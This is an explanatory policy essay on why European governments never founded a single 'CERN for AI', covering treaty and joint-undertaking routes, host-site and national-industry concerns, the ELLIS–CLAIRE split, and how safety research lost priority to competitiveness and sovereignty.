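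CERN's founders went through these steps fairly quickly. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert counts from December 1949, when the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory. Delegates began drafting the convention in the spring of 1952 and finished about 13 months later, and ratification took another 15 months. Seifert puts the total at almost four and a half years, but the treaty took effect in September 1954, about four years and nine months after de Broglie's proposal.

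A joint undertaking starts with a proposal from the Commission. The Council consults the European Parliament and the EU's Economic and Social Committee, then adopts a regulation by qualified majority, so no single country can block it. The new body still has to form a board and hire staff, which EuroHPC found much harder than getting approval.

This quicker route would give a safety laboratory less independence. The EU could turn the laboratory towards industrial products by changing the regulation that governs it, just as it added gigafactories to EuroHPC's mandate. A joint undertaking that relies on the EU budget also faces uncertainty about its future every seven years.

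To set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), at least three member states draft statutes and apply to the Commission, which checks the application and establishes the consortium by a formal decision. The members then have to provide the money or computing they promised. This route suits a small group of willing countries, but it protects a laboratory less than a treaty would if those countries lose interest.

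There is some documentary evidence that legal obstacles played a part. ELLIS described an intergovernmental organisation as "more complex" than the rest of its plan, and Petropoulos and colleagues chose a joint undertaking partly for its speed. But none of the proposals appears to have led to a treaty that governments signed and then failed to ratify. The expected delay may have discouraged governments from starting. If they had begun when CLAIRE launched in June 2018 and taken as long as CERN did, the treaty would have taken effect in March 2023, eight months before CLAIRE asked for its moonshot.

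### Sites, returns and national companies

A single laboratory needs one host country, and the other governments have to pay for jobs and prestige in another country. The best evidence that this mattered is a Commission source's prediction in 2024 that member states would struggle to agree on a location for EDIRAS. However, no public record shows governments trying and failing to choose a site for a CERN for AI.

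CERN's founders considered Danish, Dutch, Swiss and French sites and, according to Seifert, settled quickly on Geneva. They chose Switzerland for its neutrality and international accessibility, according to Swissinfo. The Commission ruled out a Swiss site for its own plan when it aimed the gigafactories at EU countries. In SRF's *Schweiz riskiert Ausschluss aus dem «Cern für KI»*, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argued for wider membership, saying a larger group would be more successful.

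Governments that fund a laboratory may also want contracts and jobs in return. The European Space Agency, one of CLAIRE's models, directs contracts to companies in the countries that pay for its programmes. This would be difficult for an AI laboratory. Under the Centre's design, about €410 million of a €1 billion contribution would go on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

Reddel and Pataki proposed a different kind of return, in which participating countries would receive dividends, datasets and research. They suggested that revenue could also fund more research or lower individuals' taxes. That might appeal to a country without a large AI industry, but it depends on the laboratory making money. The need for returns may have made countries hesitate, but there is little direct evidence that it stopped any proposal.

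Support for national companies may be another reason. Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Emmanuel Macron announced that companies had committed €109 billion to AI development, according to The Decoder. With that much private investment at home, he may have had less reason to share control of a public laboratory abroad. France also has Mistral, which might see the laboratory as a competitor for staff and public money.

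France was one of the first two countries behind the Frontier AI Initiative and is a founder of EFAI, so its government was evidently willing to pool some research. The plan it chose would pass successful projects to private companies. This would fit a policy of protecting national industry, but it might equally reflect a belief that companies are better at selling products.

### A choice between two groups of scientists

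In 2018 ELLIS asked politicians for several laboratories, while CLAIRE made a rival appeal for a central hub. Stix's *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) suggested both CERN and the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme, as possible inspirations, so the precedents offered different models too.

The split gave officials an easy way to support scientists without founding a central laboratory. They could fund a network, which ELLIS wanted and CLAIRE regarded as one part of its plan. The EU's funding fits this explanation, since TAILOR and ELSA were both networks.

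But the two groups also campaigned together for large-scale computing and got less of it than they wanted. Their division probably affected the form of what Europe built more than how much governments were willing to spend.

In *The RAISE trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations later tried to satisfy both those who wanted a single site and those who wanted a distributed network. It proposed an independent institution with a central hub for foundational research and a network across the continent. The Commission chose online platforms, grants and pledges for RAISE, so this compromise did not overcome the reluctance to found an institution.

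### Whether safety content helped or hurt

No official appears to have publicly opposed one of these proposals because it included safety research, and the proposals' outcomes don't suggest that safety was the deciding factor. The 2018 ELLIS letter included no safety work, yet governments did not create the organisation it described. The moonshot's two associations said little about safety and received no €100 billion. The AI Safety Project was entirely about safety, and nobody built it as an international laboratory. Cost and the need for binding commitments fit these outcomes better, though nine proposals are too few for a proper test.

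Safety may have helped a little at first. Von der Leyen could present European AI as distinctive because it would be trustworthy, and the partners in the Frontier AI Initiative promised models that were more reliable as well as more capable. Later descriptions of the official projects put more weight on other aims:

| Date | Official text or event | How officials described the aim |
|---|---|---|
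| July 2023 | Request to the science advisers | Speeding up the responsible use of AI in science |
| 2025 | Call for evidence on AI in science | Addressing a threat to "the speed and quality of scientific output" |
| Late 2025 | Frontier AI Initiative | Models that are "more capable" and "more reliable" |
| Early 2026 | Call for the Expert Forum | "competitiveness, sovereignty and security" in trustworthy frontier AI |
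| December 2026 | EFAI's launch | New breakthroughs and European sovereignty |

Both officials and advocates put the economic case first. The call for evidence, as quoted in the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence*, was about the effect of slow AI adoption on European science. The Centre's response began with research capabilities, competitiveness and dependence on foreign technology, then argued that the deeper problem was a lack of trustworthy European AI.

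The political setting had changed too. The Decoder cites Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who noticed that earlier AI summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on risks, while the Paris summit of February 2025 emphasised benefits. Discussion of risks in Paris mostly took place at side events. By November 2026, the EU's envoy for industrial AI was asking for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews. When EFAI launched, Super Express described technological independence as one of EFAI's ambitions.

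This evidence fits the view that safety lost priority as competitiveness and sovereignty became the main aims, but it doesn't show that officials removed a safety programme. A speech, a call for experts and a launch announcement have different purposes, so one may leave out the word "safety" for that reason alone. None of the earlier official texts had reserved money or computing for safety research in a shared laboratory.

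The Commission still addressed safety through the AI Act and its own guidelines for researchers, and von der Leyen called for pacing frontier development shortly before EFAI's launch. But safety seems to have become a matter for regulators, guidelines and diplomacy, while the shared projects dealt with science and industry.

Regulators do not yet have reliable tests to enforce, which weakens the case for that division. The people best placed to develop better tests need their own chips and models to do so. Minutes of the seven governments' negotiations might show whether anyone asked for such work at EFAI. Judging by the public evidence, officials are more likely to have assumed that safety was someone else's responsibility than to have decided against it.
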